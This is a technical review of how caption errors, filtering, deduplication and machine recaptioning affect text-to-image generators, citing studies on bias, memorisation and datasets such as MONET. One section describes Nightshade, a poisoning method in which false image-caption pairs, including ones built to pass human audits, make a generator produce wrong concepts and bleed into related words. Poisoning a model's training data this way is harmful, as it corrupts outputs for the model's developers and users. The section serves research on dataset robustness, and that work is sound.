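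On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent random errors, the method reduced the class-by-class FID from 30.45 to 15.92, still worse than the 10.23 that ordinary training reached on clean labels. The overall FID got slightly worse, from 2.07 to 2.43. On Clothing-1M, a million pictures from the web of which only 61.5 per cent have the right label, the FID fell from 6.67 to 4.94, but a test of how well the pictures matched their classes improved only from 46.5 to 47.8 per cent. The table of errors for this dataset was estimated from 25,000 pictures with both a noisy label and a corrected one.

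The method is hard to transfer to captions. Clothing-1M has only 14 classes, while the possible captions are practically unlimited, so nobody can list how often each one replaces another. Later work on the problem includes *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) and *DELTA* (2025), which deals with weak annotations but is also about models that take labels.

Missing names are a harder case. Na and colleagues' proof requires that the table of errors can be inverted, meaning that the pattern of given labels contains enough information to recover the true ones. If the actress and the other women all have the caption "woman in a red dress", their rows in the table are identical and the table can't be inverted. The missing information then has to come from outside the captions.

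### Errors that point the same way

Systematic errors can do harm even when they are rare across a dataset, because a generator learns each word from only a small share of the captions. For *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B. More than 92 per cent of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04 per cent of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1 per cent. Errors in a tiny share of all captions could therefore affect a large share of the captions that contain a particular word.

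They then showed that people could exploit this. When they added pictures of cats with captions about dogs to the training data, the models began to generate cats for prompts about dogs. The number of false pairs was tiny compared with the size of the datasets used to train large generators. Developers often update an existing model with a newer, smaller collection of pictures, and errors in that collection may then matter more than the average error rate across everything the model has seen.

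False pairs aimed at "fantasy art" also damaged the results for related words, including "dragon" and the name of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. This is probably because the text encoder gives related words similar numbers, so a change to one affects the others. A model can therefore produce the wrong pictures for an artist's name even if every caption containing that name is correct. When Shan and colleagues attacked many separate concepts in the same model, its general ability to make meaningful pictures broke down.

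They proposed the technique as a way for artists to discourage companies from using their work without permission. The more advanced version uses pictures that seem to people to be normal and correctly captioned, so the manual checks in an ordinary audit wouldn't find them.

Accidental errors usually have weaker effects than this. Shan and colleagues point out that ordinary web pictures vary greatly in composition, and their captions in wording, so their effects partly cancel. They designed their own pairs to avoid this cancellation. Peng and Jin found a similar pattern in the adjustments that individual training examples make to a model. Adjustments from correct examples tended to agree, with an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical. Those from randomly corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero.

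Accidental errors wouldn't cancel in this way if they were consistent. Peng and Jin give the example of a dataset that always labels wolves "husky". They tested systematic mislabelling only on classifiers, where it reduced accuracy far more than random errors did. On the web, such errors could come from a shop template, an automatic tagging program, or a news site that regularly puts the director's name on photographs of the leading actor.

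### What captions mention and prompts leave out

People who write captions tend to mention what is unusual and omit what they expect readers to assume. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that this tendency explains much of an apparent bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they drew 500 training pictures per occupation from those whose captions mentioned it. CLIP classified the people in both sets as men or women by appearance, and they kept only the pictures for which it was at least 90 per cent confident. They then calculated how much further the outputs were from an even split than the training pictures were:

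amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. Amplification is how much further G is from 50 than T is. If women are 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 per cent in the generated ones, T is 25 points from 50 and G is 40 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the average was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its data considerably. But 59.5 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions stated it more often for whichever gender was rarer in the job, as with mechanics, where they stated it for 68 per cent of the women but only 30 per cent of the men.

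Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women, and the captions leave out gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men. Women would then make up only about 10 per cent of the mechanics whose captions don't state a gender. A prompt for "a mechanic" most closely resembles those captions, so even a model that reproduced the matching pictures faithfully would show women about half as often as they appear in the training pictures as a whole.

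Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages. Leaving out captions that stated a gender reduced the amplification to 8.66 points, choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions as prompts, the amplification was only 0.68 points, and even for captions that didn't state a gender it was 2.05.

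About a third of the original gap therefore remained after the fairest comparison with ordinary prompts. It also varied with the wording, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Some of the rest may come from subtler clues in captions, such as clothing or activities, and some from CLIP, which supplied the text encoder for these models and was also used to evaluate the pictures. The study covers only two genders and two models from 2022, but the mechanism applies to any generator whose training captions contain details that its users leave out.

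It also makes uneven caption improvements risky. Adding "female" to the captions of women mechanics while leaving the men's captions alone would make prompts that state a gender work better. But it would also leave fewer women among the images whose captions resemble a plain "mechanic" prompt, so that prompt would produce men more often.

### Is mislabelling the main problem?

Around early 2023, before most of these experiments, Nicolas Müller told Metaphysic that he doubted mislabelling was a huge problem for image generators. The experiments support him on small amounts of random error, which Chen and colleagues found did no harm and often helped. Guidance should also remove many of the wrong outputs that remain. Metaphysic's example of a landscape with furniture keywords fits this too. According to the article, such captions are too rare to make a model produce a furniture showroom when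 prompted for "a mountain view".

The experiments don't support him on heavy random noise, at least in models trained on labels without guidance, or on errors that consistently attach a word to the wrong thing. His doubt may come partly from his work on classifiers, which tolerate wrong labels much better. Peng and Jin trained a classifier on all thousand ImageNet classes with half the labels wrong, and its accuracy was 74.8 per cent, slightly above the 73.8 per cent it reached on clean labels with less training. A classifier only has to give the most likely label, and the right one is still far more common than any of the 999 wrong ones, which split the other half between them. A generator samples from the whole mixture, so it can produce pictures of the wrong thing.

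Müller worried more about accidental patterns, known as shortcuts. Metaphysic gives the example of dogs, which people usually photograph from above, so most pictures of a dog also show a floor or pavement. Metaphysic also found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced very specific pictures from corporate slogans, which describe nothing visible.

Many of these shortcuts arise in a generator because captions leave information out. The caption "dog" is true but omits the pavement, so the pavement becomes part of the mixture for "dog", just as the actress became part of the mixture for "woman in a red dress". Müller called for much more thorough captions. If some captions mentioned the pavement and others mentioned grass or a sofa, the model would be more likely to learn that the ground is separate from the dog.

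## Removing mismatched pairs and repeated images

A builder who finds many bad captions can discard those pairs or write new captions for the pictures. Discarding is simpler. Software gives every pair a score, the builder chooses a threshold, and the generator trains on the pairs that score above it. Repeated images need a separate step, because a filter that scores one pair at a time can't detect that the same portrait appears 300 times.

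### Choosing a filter and a threshold

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION's filter with others by training a model on the pairs each one kept. Everyone who uses the benchmark starts from the same web pairs, trains the same kind of CLIP model for the same number of steps and runs the same 38 tests, so differences in the results come from the choice of data. The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs to the 12.8 billion of the full CommonPool. The main test is ImageNet accuracy, which is how often the model picks the right label for a photograph from a thousand options without having trained on that task.

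A model trained on the full, unfiltered pool scored 72.3 per cent. Keeping only the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised this to 76.4 per cent. Random subsets never beat the whole pool, so the gain came from which pairs the filter removed.

Because the number of training steps is fixed, training on 30 per cent of the pool uses each pair about 3.3 times instead of once. A stricter threshold gives cleaner captions but more repetition, and 30 per cent was roughly the best compromise. In the smallest pool, a filter that kept 1.4 million pairs, each used about nine times, did worse than one that kept 3.8 million.

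The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tried also selected for subject matter. It sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups of similar images and kept high-scoring pairs from the groups closest to ImageNet's pictures. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs and raised accuracy to 79.2 per cent. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing training pictures that resemble those in the test. On retrieval tests, where the model matches pictures with sentences, LAION's simpler rule did slightly better, at 62.0 against 60.8.

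Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model for filtering in *Data Filtering Networks*. They started from OpenAI's model and trained it further on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, then on three smaller, carefully labelled datasets. They used it to select the top 15 per cent of CommonPool, and a model trained on those pairs reached 81.4 per cent.

A model's own accuracy was a poor guide to how well it filtered. One CLIP model did about 30 per cent worse than OpenAI's on ImageNet but was just as good a filter. The data used to train the filter mattered more. Fang and colleagues took 10 million well-captioned pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered ones. The model's recognition accuracy declined steadily, but its filtering performance fell sharply as soon as a small share of the pairs were unfiltered. Training a good filter therefore requires clean data,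 and the 357 million verified pairs are private. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), a later study, had to use a substitute filter trained on the public CC12M pairs.

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem that images can get high CLIP scores when their captions only repeat the text in them. They checked 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7 per cent, the text was the only part of the image that matched the caption, as with many book covers. In another 19.1 per cent, both the text and the rest of the image matched the caption. Only 3.7 per cent had captions unrelated to the image.

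One filter finds any text in an image, paints over it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and recalculates the CLIP score. A book cover then scores badly, while a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label can still match "vintage wine". Training uses the original images. On a 64-million-pair sample of LAION, the filter raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 per cent. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered it to 25.7 per cent.

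The table compares the filters on two of the benchmark's pools.

| Filter | Tested by | ImageNet accuracy, 128 million pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gadre and colleagues | 17.6% | 72.3% |
| LAION's rule (English, score above 0.28) | Gadre and colleagues | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | Gadre and colleagues | 27.3% | 76.4% |
| CLIP score and similarity to ImageNet | Gadre and colleagues | 29.7% | 79.2% |
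| Trained filter, public data | Fang and colleagues | 28.9% | – |
| Trained filter, private data | Fang and colleagues | – | 81.4% |
| Writing painted over | Maini and colleagues | 33.0% | – |

All of these results are for CLIP models, which recognise images rather than generate them, so the ranking may not carry over to generators. For example, Gadre and colleagues found that blurring the faces in CommonPool hardly affected accuracy, but a generator trained on blurred faces would learn to draw them that way. Book covers may teach a recognition model little about objects, but a generator could need them to learn to draw legible lettering. A generator may also gain less from removing the last few random mismatches, since Chen and colleagues found that slight corruption of the captions often did no harm.

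### Good pairs that filters discard

A fixed quota can force a filter to discard good pairs. Maini and colleagues checked 500 pairs and found that about 24 per cent had captions that were either unrelated to the image or matched only the writing in it. Their filter discards half of whatever it receives, so the useful pairs it discarded had to make up at least a quarter of the sample. It removed 95 of the 103 pairs whose captions matched only the writing, but also 76 of the 234 whose captions matched pictures with no writing in them.

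Filters also discard good pictures because of their captions. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues point out in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* that common filters remove 60 to 90 per cent of pairs, however useful the images are. A filter may discard a good photograph of the Italian coast because its caption is "Italien - Ligurien". The researchers found that filtering reduces the variety of the data as well as the noise.

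Some correct captions fail the filter because CLIP handles their language poorly. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the top-30-per-cent filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5 per cent were in English, and 48 per cent of those passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30 per cent, only about 20 per cent of the other captions can have passed. The filter raised the share of English captions to 57 per cent. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so a low score is weak evidence that a caption in another language is wrong.

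The sites that did best were mostly shops and stock-photo agencies. Stock-photo sites had a pass rate 20 points higher than any other category, probably because sellers describe their pictures so that buyers can find them. Many of these pictures are for sale under licence, and some carry watermarks, which a generator could learn to draw.

### Who is filtered out

Hong and colleagues also looked at which people the filter removed. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. They also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Among these, pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1 per cent before filtering and 63.9 per cent afterwards.

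Men's share of the pictures rose only slightly, from about 59 to 62 per cent, because their pass rate was just 3.8 points higher than women's. Among young people, though, female faces were more common than male ones and passed more often, while the reverse was true among people over 20. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this tendency of groups that were already less common to lose a larger share of their pictures.

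The software guessed everyone's sex and age, and such guesses are less accurate for some groups than for others. A second method, which compared the faces with a database of people who had stated their own gender, gave pass rates of 28 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women. Neither method shows that CLIP scored people differently because of their sex. Pictures of older women might come more often from sites with poor alt text, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The resulting dataset would be just as unbalanced whichever explanation is right.

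Direct evidence from generators shows that filtering changes who appears in the output, although the filters studied targeted violent and sexual images, not mismatched captions. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI's account of preparing data for its 2022 generator, describes two versions of an earlier model, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. The filters had removed 14 per cent of the captions containing "woman" but only 6 per cent of those containing "man". OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters themselves might also be biased.

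It corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A small classifier looked at each picture and estimated the probability that it came from the unfiltered dataset and not the filtered one:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so it counts four times as much as usual. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn which broad kinds of picture had become rarer without copying the filter's exact rule. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 per cent of their original values.

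Reweighting corrects proportions but can't restore the variety the filter removed. Giving a picture a weight of 4 has much the same effect as including it four times in the dataset, so large weights on a few surviving pictures might also lead the model to copy them. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for particular kinds of graphic and hateful content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this increased the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

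### Repeated images and copying

OpenAI noticed that early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. The company generated images from 50,000 training captions, compared them with the original pictures and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include pictures of the same clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

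OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and trained a new model. It compared another 50,000 generated images with the whole training set and found no copies. Human raters slightly preferred the new model's pictures. If the captions were a random sample, the true rate of copying was probably below about 1 in 17,000. In a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, that could still leave thousands that the model can reproduce.

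*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. They picked the 350,000 most repeated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a possible copy and compared it with the training pictures. They found 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 captions. Most were of pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the test used only captions from the most repeated pictures, so it would mainly find copies of those. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of the near-copies.

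Carlini and colleagues also found that a model can copy a picture that appears only once in its training data. Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures they tried, and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such unusual pictures. They suggested that Imagen copied more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

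In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) concluded that captions contribute to copying about as much as repeated images do. They found that models trained without captions often didn't copy at all, while copying was common in models trained with them.

The mixture formula suggests why. If a caption appears with only one picture, a model that had learned its data perfectly would return that picture whenever it received the caption. This usually doesn't happen, because the model sees each pair too few times to learn it that precisely. Several hundred copies of the picture with the same caption make that outcome much more likely. If the copies have different captions, no single prompt is tied so closely to the picture.

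Somepalli and colleagues therefore tried varying the captions during training. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) lists four of their methods:

- choosing at random from 20 machine-written captions for each picture;
- adding random noise to the numbers that encode the caption;
- replacing the caption with random words;
- repeating a random word somewhere else in the caption.

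When training chooses among alternative captions, every version can still describe the picture. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) uses a detector to find objects in the picture and templates to add their names and positions to the original caption. At each training step, the software picks one of the resulting captions at random, favouring those with higher CLIP scores.

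### Finding the repeats

Matching web addresses finds only some repeated images, because the same picture often appears at many addresses in different sizes and file formats. Perceptual hashing finds most of these copies. Aubin and colleagues used a version for MONET that turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It then records 64 of these measurements as ones or zeros, depending on whether each is above or below the median. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their 64 digits differ.

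Resizing or recompressing a picture hardly changes the digits, so these copies have a distance of about 0 to 4. Flipping or cropping it changes many of them. The method can also match unrelated pictures with similar layouts. Aubin and colleagues found a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug within a distance of 1, because each was a small object on a plain background.

Copy-detection embeddings handle more kinds of editing. Aubin and colleagues used SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a model trained to recognise edited copies, which turns each picture into 512 numbers. They found the 64 closest neighbours of every picture and treated any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 as a copy. From each group of copies they kept the one with the best resolution and appearance. When they inspected pairs by hand, those above 0.75 were generally cropped, flipped, recoloured or watermarked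 copies. Pairs just below 0.75 were often different pictures from the same series.

OpenAI calculated that finding duplicates by comparing every picture in its dataset with every other one would take hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. It instead sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters of similar images and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. This found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs in a test, and repeating it with five different clusterings found 97 per cent.

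### Templates with one changed region

Print-on-demand shops create repeats that are harder to detect. Their software pastes thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt, rug or phone case, so the pictures are identical except in one region. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that duplicate detection on LAION data missed many of these variants.

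Perceptual hashes and copy-detection embeddings both summarise the whole picture. A large new design on a shirt changes the pattern of light and dark that the hash records, and it can change the embedding enough to push the similarity below the threshold. But the generator is still trained on the same shirt, folds and background thousands of times, and can learn to reproduce them while varying the design. The method Carlini and colleagues used to find copies would also tend to miss this kind of repetition. It divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles, so one changed tile was enough to make two images count as different.

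Yarkoni and colleagues looked for such copies using ordinary shopping phrases as prompts. They collected 108 product names from shop websites, added descriptions to make prompts such as "Floral iPhone Case", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. To compare the images, they used software to mask the part where the design goes, and they also searched by eye. They identified 67 templates, some with a real model's face, and 43 of the 108 product names produced at least one. A builder could try the same masking on training pictures before looking for repeats, although the software missed some cases in this study.

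Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more templates but also remove useful pictures. Aubin and colleagues found that SSCD already wrongly matches images that differ only in their writing. Two bar charts with the same design but completely different data had a similarity of 0.92, and two quotations next to the same portrait had 0.91. Their pipeline would discard one image from each pair, even though both could help a generator learn to draw text. Perceptual hashing separated the charts (distance 20) but not the quotations (distance 4).

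Copying of templates is also hard to prevent after training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) compares methods that try to prevent copying while the model generates a picture. For prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a whole training picture, the best method reduced the SSCD similarity to the original from 0.875 to 0.206. For prompts that reproduced a template, the best result was 0.655, down from 0.776. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best method reduced template similarity from 0.735 to 0.556.

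Even these recent studies rely heavily on models from 2022, so they don't show how often current generators copy training images. Yarkoni and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 because earlier researchers had tested it.

### MONET from start to finish

Aubin and colleagues, for example, combined these steps to build MONET, which they released in May 2026. They started with 2.9 billion pairs, almost all from LAION and COYO, another web-scraped dataset.

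| Stage | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Discard LAION and COYO images that are smaller than 512 × 512 pixels or score below 5 for appearance | about 2.8 billion | about 91 million |
| Add four smaller collections and 14.3 million machine-made images, then remove repeats within each source | about 19.7 million repeats | 121.1 million |
| Remove images flagged as unsafe | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
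| Remove repeats across sources with perceptual hashing | 1.9 million | – |
| Remove edited copies with SSCD | 5.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Remove remaining small images | 1.9 million | – |
| Remove images from stock-photo sites | 2.4 million | – |
| Remove images with likely watermarks | 3.4 million | 103.8 million |

The first stage removed about 97 per cent of the LAION and COYO images because of their size or appearance. The appearance score comes from a model that predicts how attractive a picture is, so this stage favours polished photographs over ordinary snapshots. An audit of about 5 million images from the final dataset found roughly equal numbers of men and women, but most people were adults. European and North American settings dominated, and very light and very dark skin were less common than tones in between. Aubin and colleagues attribute these imbalances mainly to the original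 sources.

None of these stages removed a picture because its caption didn't match. LAION had already filtered its own pairs, and MONET has new captions, so a bad original caption was no longer a reason to discard a picture. Aubin and colleagues removed stock-photo sites, even though a CLIP filter would have favoured them.

Researchers tested the MONET dataset by training an image generator on it alone. The generator has about 4 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. It scored 0.74 out of 1 on GenEval, which checks whether pictures show the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and 85.56 out of 100 on DPG, which uses long, detailed prompts.

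| Model | Parameters | GenEval | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 0.43 | 63.18 |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 0.55 | 74.65 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 12 billion | 0.66 | 83.84 |
| MONET model | 4.1 billion | 0.74 | 85.56 |
| Z-Image | 6 billion | 0.84 | 88.14 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 0.87 | 88.32 |

The model did much better than the early Stable Diffusion models but not as well as the strongest ones in the comparison. Its main weakness was placing objects relative to one another, for which it scored 0.35, compared with 0.62 for Z-Image. About 13 per cent of its training pictures were generated by Z-Image and two FLUX models. Both tests measure how well a picture follows its prompt, and neither would detect copying.

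Aubin and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the original 2.9 billion. The model trained on MONET did better on GenEval, CLIP score and appearance throughout training. This comparison is direct evidence that preparing the data helps a generator, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering or removing repeats, because MONET also has new captions and generated images.

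## Rewriting captions by machine

MONET changed both the pictures and the captions, so its results can't isolate the effect of the new captions. Experiments that changed only the captions show that recaptioning (replacing or supplementing scraped captions with machine-written ones) usually helps a generator follow prompts. How much it helps depends on how long and accurate the new captions are, and on whether users' prompts resemble them.

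### The captioner behind DALL·E 3

Google's Parti generator used machine-written captions for part of its training data in 2022, but the practice became standard only after OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in 2023. Betker, Goh and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* and argue that people who caption web pictures name the main subject but leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number, position and colour of objects, and any writing in the picture.

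A captioner is a model that writes captions. OpenAI's works like a language model, predicting each word from the words before it, but it also receives the picture as F(i), the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces for picture i. Training adjusts the captioner to make this sum as large as possible for the captions in its training data, where t_j is word j of the caption:

Σ_j log P(t_j | earlier words, F(i))

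A captioner trained on images and text from the web produces captions like those found there, and OpenAI's tended to leave out details. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of captions that described only the main subject. OpenAI then fine-tuned a second copy of the base captioner on long captions that also described the background, style, colours and any writing in the image.

The alt text for one photograph of a bath was "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The short synthetic caption was "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The long synthetic caption mentioned three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant, and called the bathroom luxurious and its ambiance serene.

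Betker and colleagues then trained three identical generators on the same pictures for 500,000 steps, or about a billion training examples each. One used only the original captions. The other two used synthetic captions 95 per cent of the time, one with short captions and the other with long ones. They generated 50,000 pictures with each model and calculated the average CLIP score between pictures and prompts, multiplied by 100.

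The two models trained on recaptioned data scored only slightly higher than the baseline when prompted with original captions, and all the scores were between about 26 and 27. They beat the baseline by much more when prompted with long synthetic captions, with scores between about 31 and 33.5. But those prompts came from the same captioner as the models' training captions, so the test favoured models already trained on that captioner's style.

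Betker and colleagues concluded that there is "no downside to using synthetic captions". The comparison behind that conclusion used only CLIP scores, which change little in response to a wrong number, a reversed relation or an invented detail. They also don't measure how attractive or varied a model's pictures are, and later experiments found losses in both respects.

OpenAI then had to decide how much original text to keep. A generator learns accidental patterns in its captions as well as their content. If every training caption began with a space, for example, the model would work badly on prompts that didn't. A captioning model might always end with a full stop, start with "a", or write captions of the same length. Original captions vary more because many different people wrote them, so OpenAI mixed some back in by choosing at random between the original and machine-written captions whenever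 it trained the model on a picture.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" tested blends with 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent long synthetic captions. The 65 per cent blend was so far behind on every test that OpenAI dropped it midway. Among the others, CLIP scores rose with the share of synthetic captions, although the differences were well under one point. DALL·E 3 used the 95 per cent blend. It followed prompts much better than DALL·E 2, but Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions with the whole improvement, because the model had many other changes.

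### Choosing a captioner

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test on an open model in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*. They tuned PaLI, an existing Google captioner, on just 100 pictures, each with one short and one longer caption written by people. They then used the tuned captioner to recaption 10 million LAION pictures and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on them. A control model received the same extra training on the same pictures with their original alt text.

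People judged that 48.1 per cent of the recaptioned model's pictures followed their prompts from MS-COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, compared with 33.4 per cent for the control and 29.3 per cent for the original model. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the figures were 22.1, 13.2 and 15.6 per cent, in the same order. The control was trained on the same pictures, so most of the gain must come from the captions. For the prompt "A pizza near a pineapple", the original model put the pineapple on the pizza, while the recaptioned model put it alongside.

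Training on captions from a better captioner produces a better generator. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) compared three vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text. They used each model's captions to further train Stable Diffusion 1.1 on a million pictures. Captions from the largest model, InternVL2 with 76 billion parameters, improved prompt-following the most. With captions from the two smaller LLaVA models, the generator did worse on very short prompts than with the original alt text.

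*i1* (2026), a study of more than 300 training experiments by Zeng, Luo and colleagues at Princeton, also found large differences when comparing captions from five Qwen models. Public tests of vision-language models don't directly measure how well they write captions of different lengths, so a builder may need a separate test. *GPIC* (2026), which describes a large open picture collection, scores captioners against machine-written captions that people corrected for 1,520 pictures. The scores cover overall summary, counting, spatial relations, matching attributes to objects, and reading text.

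Attempts to vary one captioner's writing have had mixed results. Brack and colleagues raised the captioner's temperature, a setting that makes word choice less predictable. The generator trained on these captions made slightly more attractive and varied pictures and still followed prompts as well. They also asked the captioner to write as 20 different personas, including a photographer, a biologist and a poet. These captions varied a lot in style, but the generator became much worse at following prompts, perhaps because a persona such as the poet may describe mood instead of the objects in the picture.

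Giving each picture a new caption on every pass through the data didn't help in their experiments either. Zeng and colleagues found some benefit when pictures were scarce. With five captions per picture, they could cut a dataset from 13.7 million pictures to 400,000 with little loss. Varied captions may still be useful, since Somepalli and colleagues used them to reduce copying.

### Short, long or mixed captions

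Segalis and colleagues' short captions averaged 6 words and their long captions 21, compared with 11 for the alt text. The table shows the FID (lower is better) and how often a detector found the objects named in the prompt.

| Captions used for further training | FID | Requested objects found |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.87 | 80.8% |
| Alt text | 17.53 | 80.9% |
| Short synthetic | 14.85 | 82.0% |
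| Long synthetic | 15.61 | 86.2% |
| Half short, half long | 14.84 | 86.2% |

Short captions improved the FID but hardly helped with objects, probably because they resembled the test prompts but contained little information. Long captions helped most with objects. The mixture of short and long captions matched the better of the two on each measure.

Brack and colleagues studied length more closely by writing more than 1,000 prompts in four versions, from a few words to a detailed description, and generating ten pictures for each. Training on dense captions of up to 60 words improved prompt-following, as expected, but the model trained on the original alt text scored highest on an automatic measure of how attractive the pictures were. The dense-caption model did especially badly on the shortest prompts. Its pictures for "fog rolling into New York City" looked much alike, and its pictures for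 short prompts often had plain grey backgrounds.

A likely reason is that the model learns from what captions leave out. If every training caption describes the background when there is one, a prompt that doesn't mention a background most closely resembles the captions of pictures without one. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar effect with gender, where prompts that didn't specify gender drew on pictures whose captions didn't specify it either.

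Choosing the caption length at random for each picture largely solved the problem. The resulting model recovered much of the lost attractiveness and variety, and it had the best average PickScore, a measure that predicts which pictures people will prefer for a prompt. On a separate test of prompt-following, however, dense captions still scored slightly higher, at 0.658 against 0.650 for random lengths and 0.602 for alt text.

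There is less evidence that giving captions a fixed structure helps. For *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) captioned 19 million pictures with four numbered sentences on the subject, setting, aesthetics and camera view. They then trained two generators further on these captions and, separately, on the same sentences in random order. The fixed order raised an automatic score for how well images match the prompt from 0.856 to 0.863 for one model and from 0.812 to 0.828 for the other. In shorter training runs the gain was 0.003 at most, and on one measure there was none. Both versions used the same new sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with alt text.

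Long captions can also describe a picture's faults. The developers of MOSS-Image, a generator released in October 2026, removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures from about 5 billion images but did no further filtering at that stage. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the captions mention any watermarks, blurred faces and compression marks that remain. If a caption names a watermark, the model should be less likely to learn it as part of the subject. The report doesn't separately measure how much this contributed to the finished model.

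### Why dense captions alone can also win

*Lens* (2026), Microsoft's paper on its generator of the same name, reached a different conclusion from Brack and colleagues. The developers trained three small generators on the same 130 million pictures, changing only the captions. One had brief captions, such as "a photo of a cat", another had detailed ones, and the third had an equal mixture. The detailed captions gave the best results on GenEval, one of the prompt-following tests used for MONET. The developers therefore trained the full model only on detailed captions. GPT-4.1 wrote these for 800 million pictures, and they averaged 109 words.

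The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. GenEval doesn't reward attractive backgrounds or variety, which were the main advantages of random caption lengths. The teams also used different models. Brack and colleagues started from a 2022 generator that was already trained on short alt text and accepted only 77 tokens, while the Lens models used language models as text encoders and were trained on far more pictures.

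The other likely explanation is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training models with different shares of long and short synthetic captions. They then gave each model GenEval's short prompts unchanged, repeated 12 times, and rewritten as a descriptive paragraph. GenEval scores run from 0 to 1.

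| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

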